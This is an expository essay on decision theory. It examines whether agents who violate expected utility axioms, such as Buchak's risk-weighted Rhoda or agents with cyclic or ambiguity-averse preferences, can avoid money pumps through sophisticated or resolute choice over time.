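# Sophisticated choice and money pumps against agents that do not maximize expected utility

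## Four ways of choosing over time

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. An agent that conforms to it assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and ranks prospects (lotteries over outcomes) by their probability-weighted average utility. Critics of the theory have described agents who rank prospects differently and seem perfectly sensible. Defenders have often answered with a money pump, which is a series of offers in which an agent following its preferences pays for something it could have kept for free. The agent knows about all the offers in advance, so it can presumably plan for them, which raises the question of whether an agent that violates expected utility theory can protect itself by looking ahead.

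### The axioms, and an agent who breaks one

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) lists four axioms that together entail expected utility theory, at least for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Three of them are Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity. Completeness requires that, of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse, so no prize is good enough to justify every risk.

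The fourth axiom, Independence, causes most of the trouble. The economist Gianna Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, gives it in a form due to Paul Samuelson. Take any prospects A, B and Q and any probability p greater than zero. Then A is at least as good as B if and only if

(A with probability p, otherwise Q) is at least as good as (B with probability p, otherwise Q).

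Under the axiom, mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two the agent prefers. The rationale is that if a coin lands tails, you get Q whatever you chose, so your choice matters only if it lands heads, and then you are choosing between A and B.

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, denies that rational agents must obey Independence. On her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, an agent may also care about where an outcome stands among the possible results of an act, and may give the worse results more weight than their probability warrants. Order the outcomes of an act from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of xᵢ. The value of the act is then

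u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts from the utility she is sure to get and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. In Buchak's example, Rhoda has r(p) = p². A fair coin toss for 100 units of utility or nothing has an expected utility of 50, but Rhoda values it at 25 because r(½) = ¼.

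Rhoda now has a utility of 0 for no money, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, and is offered four lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. L1 is $1 million for sure. L2 is a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. L3 is an 11% chance of $1 million and L4 is a 10% chance of $5 million, each with nothing otherwise. The table lays them out by whether some event E of probability 0.11 occurs. "The gamble" in the table is a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

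| Lottery | If E occurs (0.11) | If E does not occur (0.89) | Value to Rhoda | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | the gamble | $1 million | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| L3 | $1 million | nothing | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| L4 | the gamble | nothing | 0.02 | 0.20 |

To value L2, Rhoda starts at 0, because she might get nothing. Her 0.99 chance of at least $1 million adds 0.99² = 0.9801, and her 0.10 chance of $5 million adds 0.10² = 0.01. She values the others the same way, so she prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3.

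No expected-utility maximizer has that pair of preferences, whatever its utilities. Suppose it prefers L1 to L2. Then

u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.89·u($1M) + 0.01·u($0).

Take 0.89·u($1M) from both sides and add 0.89·u($0) to both, and the result is

0.11·u($1M) + 0.89·u($0) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.90·u($0),

which is a preference for L3 over L4. The table also makes the breach of Independence plain: L1 and L2 differ only in what happens if E occurs, and L3 and L4 differ in exactly the same way.

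Lotito describes Rhoda's pattern of answers as the most common one when experimenters put the problem to people. Rhoda answers this way because a change of one percentage point in probability matters more to her near certainty than near zero. When her chance of at least $1 million falls from 100% to 99%, she loses 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, which is more than the 0.01 she gains from the chance of $5 million. When it falls from 11% to 10%, she loses only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021, which is much less than the same gain of 0.01.

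### The plan and the later choice

So far Rhoda has made only single choices. Problems arise when she chooses in stages, which Lotito illustrates with an urn that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described in 1968. The urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize, and a white ball lets you choose between $1 million and the gamble. At 8:55 you announce what you will choose if you draw a white ball. At 9:00 you draw, and at 9:05, if the ball was white, you choose. Raiffa asked whether your choice at 9:05 would depend on what the orange prize had been, and whether your announcement at 8:55 would differ from your choice at 9:05. Most of us would like to answer no to both questions, and anyone who does is committed to Independence.

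Let the orange prize be $1 million. At 8:55, announcing "$1 million" amounts to picking L1 and announcing "the gamble" amounts to picking L2, so Rhoda announces that she will take the $1 million. She then draws a white ball. She now values the $1 million at 1 and the gamble at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.653, so she takes the gamble.

Her utilities and her weighting function have not changed in those ten minutes, and she has learned only which ball she drew, a possibility her plan covered. But now that she has drawn a white ball, she can no longer win the sure million from the orange balls, and she has lost the near-certainty of winning that made the gamble's risk of nothing matter so much to her. Had the orange prize been nothing, she would have announced the gamble and taken it. The economist Mark Machina pointed out, in a 1989 analysis that Lotito follows, that someone with Allais's preferences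 who would rather have the sure million than the gamble departs from the plan when the orange prize is nothing. So anyone with Allais's pattern and a strict preference between the $1 million and the gamble will depart from her plan with one of the two urns, so long as she treats each new choice as a fresh start.

### Myopic, naive, sophisticated, resolute

Economists first studied this gap between plan and conduct in choices without risk. Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over several years and gives less weight to pleasures that are further off. Unless he discounts the future at a constant rate, the relative weight he gives to 1957 and 1958 will change between 1956 and 1957, and he will abandon his plan. If he does not foresee this, he is what Strotz called a spendthrift. If he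 does, he can commit himself in advance to his original plan, or he can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow.

Later writers turned these possibilities into general ways of choosing. They are easiest to define on a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur, with a node for each. A plan is a set of instructions covering every choice node that one could reach by following it.

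A *myopic* chooser treats each choice as if it were the last. A *naive* chooser surveys all the plans in the tree and starts on the one that now looks best, without asking whether she will carry it out. Lotito, like some of the earlier literature, does not distinguish the two. Gustafsson does, and traces the naive chooser to Robert Pollak (1968) and Peter Hammond (1976). They differ when an agent must pay now for a later opportunity. A myopic chooser never pays for an option that has no value in itself, because she treats the current choice as her last and considers only the price, whereas a naive chooser pays if the plan that now looks best begins with that payment.

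*Sophisticated choice*, a name that also goes back to Pollak and Hammond, generalizes Strotz's second remedy. The agent reasons by backward induction. She first predicts what she would do at the last choice nodes, then uses those predictions to choose at the earlier ones. She rules out any plan she predicts she would abandon.

*Resolute choice* comes from the work of the philosopher Edward McClennen, especially his 1990 book. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even when she would otherwise have chosen differently. A sophisticated agent also acts as she planned, but Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that she lets her later choices constrain the plan, while a resolute agent lets the plan constrain her later choices.

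Hammond's example was a person wondering whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to enjoy it for a while and then stop, and he would rather abstain than become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to go on. A naive chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser realises that he would not stop once he started, so he compares abstaining with addiction and abstains. A resolute chooser starts and then stops.

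That example depends on a drug that changes what the person wants. Rhoda needs no such thing, which makes her the more interesting case.

### A pump that catches the naive chooser

Suppose Rhoda holds L2 and a small bonus worth 0.005 units of utility to her however the lottery turns out. She may trade L2 and the bonus for L1. If she trades and E then occurs, she may swap her $1 million for the gamble. The same draw determines both whether E occurs and whether the gamble wins. She knows all of this before she starts.

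She has three plans, and their payoffs in utility are as follows.

| Plan | E does not occur (0.89) | E occurs, gamble wins (0.10) | E occurs, gamble loses (0.01) | Value to Rhoda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the trade | 1.005 | 2.005 | 0.005 | 0.9951 |
| Trade, then keep the $1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade, then swap | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9901 |

If Rhoda is naive, she picks the plan with the highest value, which is to trade and then keep the $1 million. She gives up L2 and the bonus. If E does not occur, she gets $1 million, but she would have had $1 million and the bonus if she had refused the trade. If E occurs, she values the gamble at 1.653 and the $1 million at 1, so she swaps. She then holds the same gamble that L2 would have given her, again without the bonus. Either way, she is 0.005 worse off than if she had kept L2. Her plan is what is usually called dominated,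 meaning that some other plan in the tree does better however chance turns out. A myopic Rhoda makes the same two choices, since she prefers L1 to L2 with the bonus when she considers the trade on its own.

Any bonus worth more than zero and less than 0.0099, the gap between L1 and L2, would work.

If Rhoda is sophisticated, she starts at the end of the tree and correctly predicts that she will swap if E occurs. Trading therefore gets her L2, worth 0.9901, while refusing gets her L2 with the bonus, worth 0.9951. She refuses, so her foresight stops the pump.

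She does, however, pass up the plan she liked best, worth 1, which was available in the tree. A resolute Rhoda carries out that plan. She trades, and if E occurs she declines the swap and takes the $1 million, although she would take the gamble if offered the same two options as a fresh choice.

McClennen used a tree of the same shape, with lotteries from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The agent prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. She can accept a lottery that pays $2,401 with probability 0.34 and $1 otherwise, or she can wait. If she waits, she has a 34% chance of getting to choose between the sure $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise gets nothing. Unless she is resolute, an agent who waits, planning to take the chance on $2,500, will take the $2,400 when the time comes. She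 then gets exactly a dollar less than the first lottery would have paid, whatever happens. A sophisticated agent accepts the first lottery. A resolute agent waits and then takes the chance on $2,500.

McClennen showed that Independence follows from a few principles about choice over time, so an agent who violates it must give up at least one of them. This is why each way of choosing has some awkward feature. The naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency, the principle that one later does what one planned to do. The sophisticated chooser keeps dynamic consistency but gives up the principle that a plan is worth as much as the prospect it leads to. In a single choice, Rhoda would take L1 over L2 plus the bonus, but she refuses to set out on a plan that would give her L1 if she followed it. The resolute chooser gives up separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only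 on what can still be reached from it.

Machina developed one way of giving up separability. On his approach, a risk that an agent ran but that didn't come to pass is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and she may still take it into account. If Rhoda reasons this way, she still counts the 0.89 chance of an orange ball when she is holding a white one. She compares L1 with L2 again, 1 against 0.9901, and keeps her million. Whether a rational agent may reason this way is disputed.

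Buchak holds that sophisticated and resolute choice can each vindicate an agent like Rhoda. The philosopher Rachael Briggs denies that sophisticated choice can, and some money pumps do work against an agent who foresees all her own choices.

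## Money pumps that foresight stops and money pumps that it does not

The best-known money pumps target agents whose preferences run in a circle. In Gustafsson's example, you like your coffee sweet, but you cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. You can taste the difference between one and three. When you cannot taste a difference, you prefer less sugar. So you prefer one lump (A) to two (B), two to three (C), and three to one. No utility function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A.

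### One trade and then a stop

Suppose an agent with these preferences holds A. An exploiter will offer her C in exchange for A. If she accepts, he will offer her B for C, and if she accepts again, he will offer to return A for B and a small fee. A− denotes A with the fee paid, and the fee is small enough that she still prefers A− to B. She also prefers C to A−, since she prefers C even to A. A myopic agent accepts all three trades and ends with A−, so she has paid the fee to get back the coffee she started with.

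The agent knows about all three offers from the start. She must for the argument to work, because losing money to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. But a sophisticated agent can use this knowledge. At the third offer she would take A− over B. She would therefore refuse the second offer, because accepting it would lead to A− and she prefers to keep C. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her C, while refusing it leaves her with A. She accepts the first offer, keeps C and pays nothing.

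The philosopher Frederic Schick wrote in 1986 that an agent who sees where the trades are heading "need not act as if he wore blinders". McClennen agreed in his 1990 book that a sophisticated chooser escapes the pump. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz explained why this holds for preference cycles of any length. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts the final result of trading. If refusing the first trade ends the offers, she makes that trade only when she prefers the final result to what she already has, so she can't end up with something she likes less.

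### An exploiter who comes back

That reasoning fails if the offers continue after a refusal. In the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz discovered a pump that exploits this. There are still three rounds, but if the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it in the next round. In the last round the agent accepts whatever the exploiter offers, since she prefers it to what she holds and no more offers will follow. The table shows the backward reasoning from that round.

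| Where she is | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, holding C | B, then A− | C, then B | Accept, since she prefers A− to B |
| Round 2, holding A | C, then B | A, then C | Accept, since she prefers B to C |
| Round 1, holding A | A− in the end | B in the end | Accept, since she prefers A− to B |

She knowingly makes all three trades and pays the fee. Adding rounds doesn't help her. She expects to accept every later offer, so accepting the present one moves her final holding one step further round the cycle, which she always prefers. Rabinowicz proved by induction that a sophisticated agent will trade at every opportunity, however many options and rounds there are, so long as the fees never outweigh her preferences.

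### Trusting yourself after a mistake

Ken Binmore, Philip Pettit, Robert Sugden and others have objected to backward induction because it requires an agent to predict that she would choose rationally at every later node, including nodes she could reach only by choosing irrationally. It is not obvious why she should expect to choose rationally at those nodes. Dougherty pointed out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) that this matters for the pump with repeated offers. To use backward induction there, the agent must predict what she would do in round 2 if she had refused in round 1, even though that refusal would have been a mistake according to backward induction.

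Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, show how an agent could escape for this reason. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first trade, she would start choosing badly, refuse the other two and be left with C. If she refuses the first trade, she expects to choose well afterwards and end with B. She prefers B to C, so she refuses. Her expectations are consistent because accepting would itself be irrational, and she predicts bad choices only after accepting. Ruling this out requires the demanding assumption that a rational agent would trust her own rationality even after choosing irrationally.

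Dougherty's own remedy does not use backward induction. His agent starts with a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. The exploiter offers her strawberry for vanilla and some money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate, and he makes each offer regardless of how she responds to the others. Whatever she does about the other two offers, each trade replaces a flavour with one she prefers. So she accepts all three and ends up with the same three pints and less money. But as Dougherty acknowledges, someone with circular preferences over single pints may not have circular preferences once she owns several, and she would then escape the pump. The argument also fails if accepting one trade affects whether the agent accepts the next.

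Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a more general solution, which they call the Upfront Money Pump, in which the exploiter asks for the money first. The agent holds A. The exploiter first offers her A−, which means paying the fee for nothing. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses again, he offers C for A. The offers end once she accepts one. At the third offer she would take C, so at the second she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first she is therefore choosing between A− and B, so she pays.

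At every node of this tree, the choice that backward induction prescribes leaves nothing further to choose. It is therefore enough to assume that the agent stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, as long as she has made no irrational choice. The proof runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. Then she would face the second offer with her trust in herself intact.
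2. Suppose it were rational to refuse that one too. Then she would face the third offer, still rational, and take C. But she could have had B, which she prefers, so refusing the second offer was not rational after all. She would have taken B.
3. In that case, refusing the first offer gets her B when she could have had A−, which she prefers. So refusing the first offer was not rational either.

Nothing in this depends on what she would do after a mistake.

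The loss can be large. Suppose that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, she still prefers it even if it costs one cent more than the other. The exploiter can then begin by asking $1,000,000.02 to let her keep A. If she refuses, the exploiter offers B for a cent less, then C for another cent less, and keeps cycling through the three options for about a hundred million offers, ending with C for one cent. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz conclude by the same reasoning that she accepts the first offer.

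### A pump against Rhoda

Rhoda, the agent with Allais's preferences, ranks prospects by a number, so her preferences are never cyclic and none of these pumps works against her. The pump in the previous section did target her, but foresight stopped it because she could protect herself by refusing a trade, without paying anything. In Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump, she has to pay for that protection. This pump has forerunners in Hammond's work and in Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), which reworked Hammond's case for the axioms into an argument from sure losses.

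Rhoda now holds L1, the sure $1 million. She may pay a fee worth 0.005 units of utility to end all further offers. If she declines and the event E occurs, the exploiter will offer her the gamble (a 10/11 chance of $5 million) in exchange for the $1 million.

| Plan | E does not occur (0.89) | E occurs, gamble wins (0.10) | E occurs, gamble loses (0.01) | Value to Rhoda at the start | Expected utility |
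|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Decline, then keep the $1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decline, then take the gamble | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |

She likes the second plan best, and it costs nothing, but she foresees that she would not carry it out, since she will prefer the gamble to the million if E occurs. Declining the fee therefore gets her L2, worth 0.9901, while paying it gets her 0.995 for certain, so she pays. If she had refused every offer, she would have kept the whole million whatever happened, so her plan is dominated. She would pay any fee worth less than 0.0099, the difference in value between L1 and L2.

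A naive Rhoda sets out on the second plan, declines to pay the fee, and takes the gamble if E occurs. She ends up with L2, which she liked less than L1 at the start, but L2 is not dominated, because it beats the sure million whenever the gamble wins. A myopic Rhoda also declines, because she sees only a fee with nothing in return. The fee protects Rhoda against her own later choice, and she has a reason to pay it only if she foresees that choice, so the foresight that stops the first pump exposes her to this one.

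An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities also expects to take the gamble if E occurs, since it values the gamble at 20/11, or about 1.82. At the start, it declines to pay the fee because declining has an expected utility of 1.09 and paying has one of 0.995. If E occurs, it takes the gamble as planned. It would have made the same choice in advance, so it has no reason to pay to prevent it.

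The pump as described requires Rhoda to have Allais's pattern of preferences and also to prefer the gamble to the sure million. If an agent prefers the million, the exploiter can start her with L4 instead and, if E occurs, offer her $1 million in exchange for the gamble. She would accept, which would turn L4 into L3. Because she prefers L4 to L3, she pays him beforehand not to make the offer. An agent exactly indifferent between the million and the gamble escapes both versions.

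Gustafsson has another pump that needs only the Allais pattern and some mild assumptions, and it also works on Rhoda. Suppose a fair coin will give her L3 if it lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, the exploiter will let her exchange L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, at a price of 0.006. She would accept either exchange, because L4 at that price is worth 0.014 to her, against 0.0121 for L3, and L1 is worth 0.994, against 0.9901 for L2. Before the toss, however, she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the exchanges. Rhoda foresees that she will pay 0.006 for the same odds, so she pays 0.003 before the toss to call the exchanges off, although she could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

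### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists six assumptions behind the Independence Money Pump. In plain words, they are:

- The agent uses backward induction, at least at nodes she can reach without choosing irrationally.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
- Whenever a rational agent prefers one prospect to another, she would still prefer it with some small fee attached.
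- Separability holds, so only what is still reachable matters.
- The decision tree is possible.
- If some set of preferences would force an agent into irrationality in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational everywhere, even for an agent who will never meet an exploiter.

A resolute Rhoda rejects separability. She declines the fee, declines the gamble if E occurs, and keeps her million for free.

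Even if all six assumptions hold, they support only a weak version of Independence, on which mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third never *reverses* a preference. The full axiom also says that mixing never wipes a preference out. Consider an agent who prefers A to B but is indifferent between the two mixtures

(A with probability p, otherwise C) and (B with probability p, otherwise C).

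She violates the full axiom, but she would pay nothing to stop one mixture from turning into the other, so the pump gets no money out of her. This matters because the weak version, even with Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity, does not entail expected utility theory.

Gustafsson closes the gap by turning her indifference into a reversal. A− is A with a fee attached, small enough that she still prefers A− to B. Mixing A− with C is worse than mixing A with C, since it is the same lottery with one prize reduced. She is indifferent between mixing A with C and mixing B with C, so she must prefer mixing B with C to mixing A− with C. This reverses her preference between A− and B on their own, so the pump works on that pair.

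This step adds the assumptions of Transitivity, Completeness, and the dominance principle that reducing a prize makes a lottery worse. Completeness excludes agents who neither prefer one mixture to the other nor are indifferent between them. The "if and only if" form of Independence given in the previous section requires one small further assumption, that an agent always prefers a prospect without a fee to the same prospect with one. The dominance principle should not trouble Buchak, who, as Gustafsson notes, accepts a stronger one. Completeness is a more serious commitment, and Gustafsson defends it with a separate money pump.

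### Paying not to know

So far the agents have known all the probabilities. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, a January 2026 paper by the philosophers Adam Elga and Johan Gustafsson, considers agents who care whether they know them. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg (1961), there are two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in urn 1 are red, and the agent has no idea of the proportion in urn 2. Someone will draw one ball from each. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on red from urn 1 than on red from urn 2, and likewise for black. No ordinary probability for urn 2 fits both preferences, since red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely.

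Elga and Gustafsson first show that such an agent has a preference she knows she will lose, whatever she learns. Call the four bets red-1, red-2, black-1 and black-2, and suppose she is about to learn whether the two balls match in colour. If they match, red-1 and red-2 pay exactly the same, so she becomes indifferent between them, and likewise between black-1 and black-2. If they don't match, red-1 pays exactly when black-2 does, and red-2 exactly when black-1 does. There are then two possibilities:

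- On learning that the balls don't match, she does not prefer red-1 to red-2. Then her original preference for red-1 over red-2 disappears whatever she learns.
- On learning that the balls don't match, she does prefer red-1 to red-2. Since red-1 now pays the same as black-2, and red-2 the same as black-1, she must prefer black-2 to black-1. Then her original preference for black-1 over black-2 disappears whatever she learns.

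Besides Completeness and Transitivity, the argument's main assumption is that once an agent has learned something, only the payoffs that are still possible affect how she compares two bets. Elga and Gustafsson distinguish this from the sure-thing principle, a close relative of Independence that concerns preferences *before* learning. Defenders of ambiguity aversion reject the sure-thing principle, so an argument that assumed it would not persuade them, but many of their theories are compatible with the weaker assumption about learning.

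The second step uses the lost preference to extract a fee. Suppose the preference that will disappear is the one for red-1 over red-2. The agent holds red-1 with a small charge already attached, which is there only to break a possible tie later. The exploiter offers her two options. She can learn whether the balls match and then, if she wishes, exchange her ticket for red-2 without the charge. Or she can pay a second small charge now and skip both the information and the exchange. She foresees that, whatever she learned, she would find red-2 at least as good as red-1, and therefore better than red-1 with a charge, so she would make the exchange. But she now prefers red-1, even with both charges, to red-2, so she pays to remain ignorant. She could have learned whether the balls match, declined the exchange and kept her ticket at no further cost.

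The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld reached a similar result much earlier, in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988). He showed that certain ambiguity-averse agents will make a series of choices leading to a lottery they regarded from the outset as worse than something they could have guaranteed. But his proof requires lotteries with externally fixed probabilities and the strong form of backward induction, in which agents trust themselves even after an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson's decision tree requires neither, and, as in the Upfront Money Pump, any choice that backward induction prescribes ends the tree. They also have a variant that works against naive and myopic agents.

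Their conclusion conflicts with a 2009 claim by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who showed that a naive ambiguity-averse agent can follow a dominated plan, but held that sophisticated choice "escapes the paradox of choosing dominated acts". That is true only if the agent can avoid the trap for free, as Rhoda could by simply refusing a trade.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had a different complaint about ambiguity aversion, that it can lead people to turn down free information. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* that this reflects trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. Anyone who accepts that reply will find it hard to object when the agent also pays a small amount to avoid the information.

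## Whether the loss shows that the preferences are irrational

Rhoda pays the fee knowingly, and paying is sensible given what she expects herself to do later. The fault, if there is one, could lie in her preferences or in the way she chooses over time. It is also possible that neither is at fault and her situation is just unfortunate.

### From trees to Independence

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Hammond (1988) blamed the preferences, using an argument that does not depend on anyone exploiting the agent. He compared two ways of presenting the same decision problem: as a tree, in which the agent chooses node by node, and as a list of the tree's plans and the prospect each leads to, from which she chooses once and for all. Hammond thought that if she cares only about consequences, she should end up with the same prospect either way. He also assumed that at any node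 she behaves as she would if the tree began there.

The short derivation of Independence uses a tree that starts with a chance event. With probability p the agent gets to choose between A and B, and otherwise she gets Q, where A, B and Q can be any prospects.

1. If she reaches the choice, she behaves as if the tree began there. So she takes A exactly when she would choose A over B in a single choice.
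2. The list for this tree has two entries, "A with probability p, otherwise Q" and "B with probability p, otherwise Q". Her behaviour must match her choice from the list, so she takes A exactly when she would pick the first entry.
3. She therefore chooses A over B exactly when she chooses the first mixture over the second.

The probability p must be greater than zero. If it were zero, both plans would lead to Q for certain, the agent would have no reason to pick one over the other from the list, and she would have to be indifferent between A and B whatever they were.

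*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) restates the argument in terms of regret. Hammond borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had noticed that his own answers to Allais's questions broke the axiom. A car buyer considers adding a radio, which would raise the price from $2,134.56 to $2,228.41. The extra cost seems trivial until he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond means regret over a foreseeable mistake like this one, not over bad luck. He proves that an agent can avoid predictable regret in every finite tree only if her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy Independence.

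Someone who sympathizes with Rhoda need not be persuaded by this. At 9:05, holding a white ball, she is glad to take the gamble, and her choice looks like a mistake only from the standpoint of 8:55. Hammond's premises rule out any conflict between the two standpoints, and a critic of Independence has no reason to accept that at the outset.

### What each chooser gives up

According to Lotito, McClennen accepted that Independence follows from premises like Hammond's and asked which of those premises to drop. Gustafsson's fee pump illustrates the drawback of each option. If Rhoda could choose a plan from a list, she would pick "decline the fee, then keep the million". Naive Rhoda adopts that plan but abandons it when E occurs. Sophisticated Rhoda does what she plans, but she pays the fee, which she would not have picked from the list. Resolute Rhoda carries out the plan she would have picked,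 but she turns down a gamble that she would have taken if the tree had begun at that point.

The economist Nathalie Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, calls an agent dynamically consistent only if the agent behaves in the tree as he would if he had to make every decision before any uncertainty was resolved. By that standard the sophisticated chooser is inconsistent too, although he knows it in advance.

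Etchart-Vincent also points out that an agent could instead reject a tacit premise of Hammond's argument, that a two-stage lottery is equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall odds. Suppose Rhoda denies this and values Raiffa's urn one stage at a time. If she draws a white ball, the gamble is worth 1.653 to her. Before the draw, she has an 11% chance of something worth 1.653 and an 89% chance of something worth 1, which comes to 1 + 0.0121 × 0.653, or about 1.008, by her formula. That beats the sure million, so she announces the gamble at 8:55 and takes it at 9:05 as planned. But L2 offers the same prizes at the same odds in a single draw, and she values it at only 0.9901. She would therefore pay to have one lottery split into two draws, which is almost as odd as the behavior she was trying to avoid.

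### Was the better plan ever available?

In their 2015 exchange, Briggs and Buchak argued over a case in which Rhoda turns down a gift. Before she chooses between L1 and L2, someone offers to tell her whether E has occurred and to give her a small bonus, worth 0.005 units of utility, for listening.

| Plan | E does not occur (0.89) | E occurs, gamble wins (0.10) | E occurs, gamble loses (0.01) | Value to Rhoda at the start |
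|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to listen, choose L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Listen, then keep to L1 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Listen, then choose L2 if E has occurred | 1.005 | 2.005 | 0.005 | 0.9951 |

Sophisticated Rhoda foresees that if she learns E has occurred, she will want L2. Listening is therefore worth 0.9951 to her, so she refuses both the information and the bonus. Had she listened and kept to L1, she would have been better off whatever happened. Buchak reconstructs Briggs's argument from this case as having two premises:

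1. Risk-weighted expected utility theory sometimes permits an agent to choose a plan when another plan available to her dominates it.
2. Choosing such a plan is irrational.

Buchak accepts the second premise and agrees that naive Rhoda is irrational, but rejects the first premise if Rhoda is sophisticated or resolute. Briggs does not dispute the resolute case, so they disagree only about whether sophisticated Rhoda could have had L1 with the bonus. Buchak compares her to a baseball fan who has no dollar-off coupon. Paying for a ticket with the coupon dominates paying full price, but the fan does nothing wrong by paying full price. Briggs answers that Rhoda does have the coupon, because she can listen and then keep to L1 when the time comes. A plan can be available to someone even if she cannot choose all of it at any single moment.

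Buchak thinks this answer mixes two pictures of what an agent is. In the first, a person is a series of time-slices that each make their own decisions. I can give my later self incentives or take options away from her, much as I can with other people, but I cannot choose for her. So it makes sense for me to treat her choices as fixed and reason backwards from them, and a plan that needs her cooperation isn't among my options. In the second, the agent is the whole person extended over time, and she chooses whole plans. L1 with the bonus is then available, but she no longer has any reason to treat her own future acts as fixed, so she should be resolute and take it. Briggs needs sophisticated choice from the first picture and the availability of the plan from the second.

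Briggs's argument can be restated for the time-slice picture with two new premises. The first is that Buchak's theory permits a sophisticated agent to make a pair of choices that is worse, for both her earlier and her later self, than some other pair. The second is that this is irrational. Buchak accepts the first premise and tests the second by imagining two people with Rhoda's attitudes, an earlier player who doesn't know whether E has occurred and a later player who does. With the numbers above, their payoffs if E has occurred are as follows, the earlier player's first.

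| | Later player keeps to L1 | Later player chooses L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier player listens | 1.005, 1.005 | 0.9951, 1.658 |
| Earlier player refuses | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The later player would choose L2, so the earlier one refuses to listen and both get 1, although both could have had 1.005. Most game theorists would call this unfortunate without calling either player irrational, since each does the best she can given what the other would do. Buchak argues that if the time-slices of one person are like two people, the same verdict applies to Rhoda. A minority of theorists hold that the two players ought to cooperate, but they would presumably also hold that Rhoda's time-slices ought to be resolute, in which case she gets the bonus.

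Gustafsson considers the same defence on behalf of agents with cyclic preferences. He grants that the agent's first choice seems rational given her preferences, but he faults the preferences themselves because they stop her from securing the better plan. This is a good answer to the coupon analogy. The fan lacks something external, a coupon, whereas only Rhoda's own later preferences keep her from her bonus. The answer also bears on the two players. Rhoda's earlier and later selves conflict because of how she weighs risk. Two expected-utility maximizers with the same utilities and initial probabilities, who differ only in what they have since learned, never get into this predicament, because whatever is best for the later one is also part of the plan that is best for the earlier one.

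Buchak could accept all this. Her considered view is that it is rational to *have* preferences that call for sophisticated or resolute choice, even though a naive agent with those preferences would suffer a loss. But in Gustafsson's pump the sophisticated agent suffers the loss, so there Buchak has to rely on the claim that the better plan is unavailable.

### Missing a bonus and paying a fee

Briggs's Rhoda passes up a bonus, while Gustafsson's agent pays for what she already has. Gustafsson thinks the difference matters, because even impeccable preferences can force an agent to pass up a sure gain. Suppose an exploiter makes you an endless series of offers that each add to your money. You may stop after any of them and keep what you have, but if you accept them all, you must give everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. If passing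 up a sure gain were a sign of irrationality, it would be irrational to prefer more money to less. So Gustafsson rests his case only on paying for what one could have kept for free. He argues that an expected-utility maximizer with foresight never has to do this, even when facing the endless series of offers.

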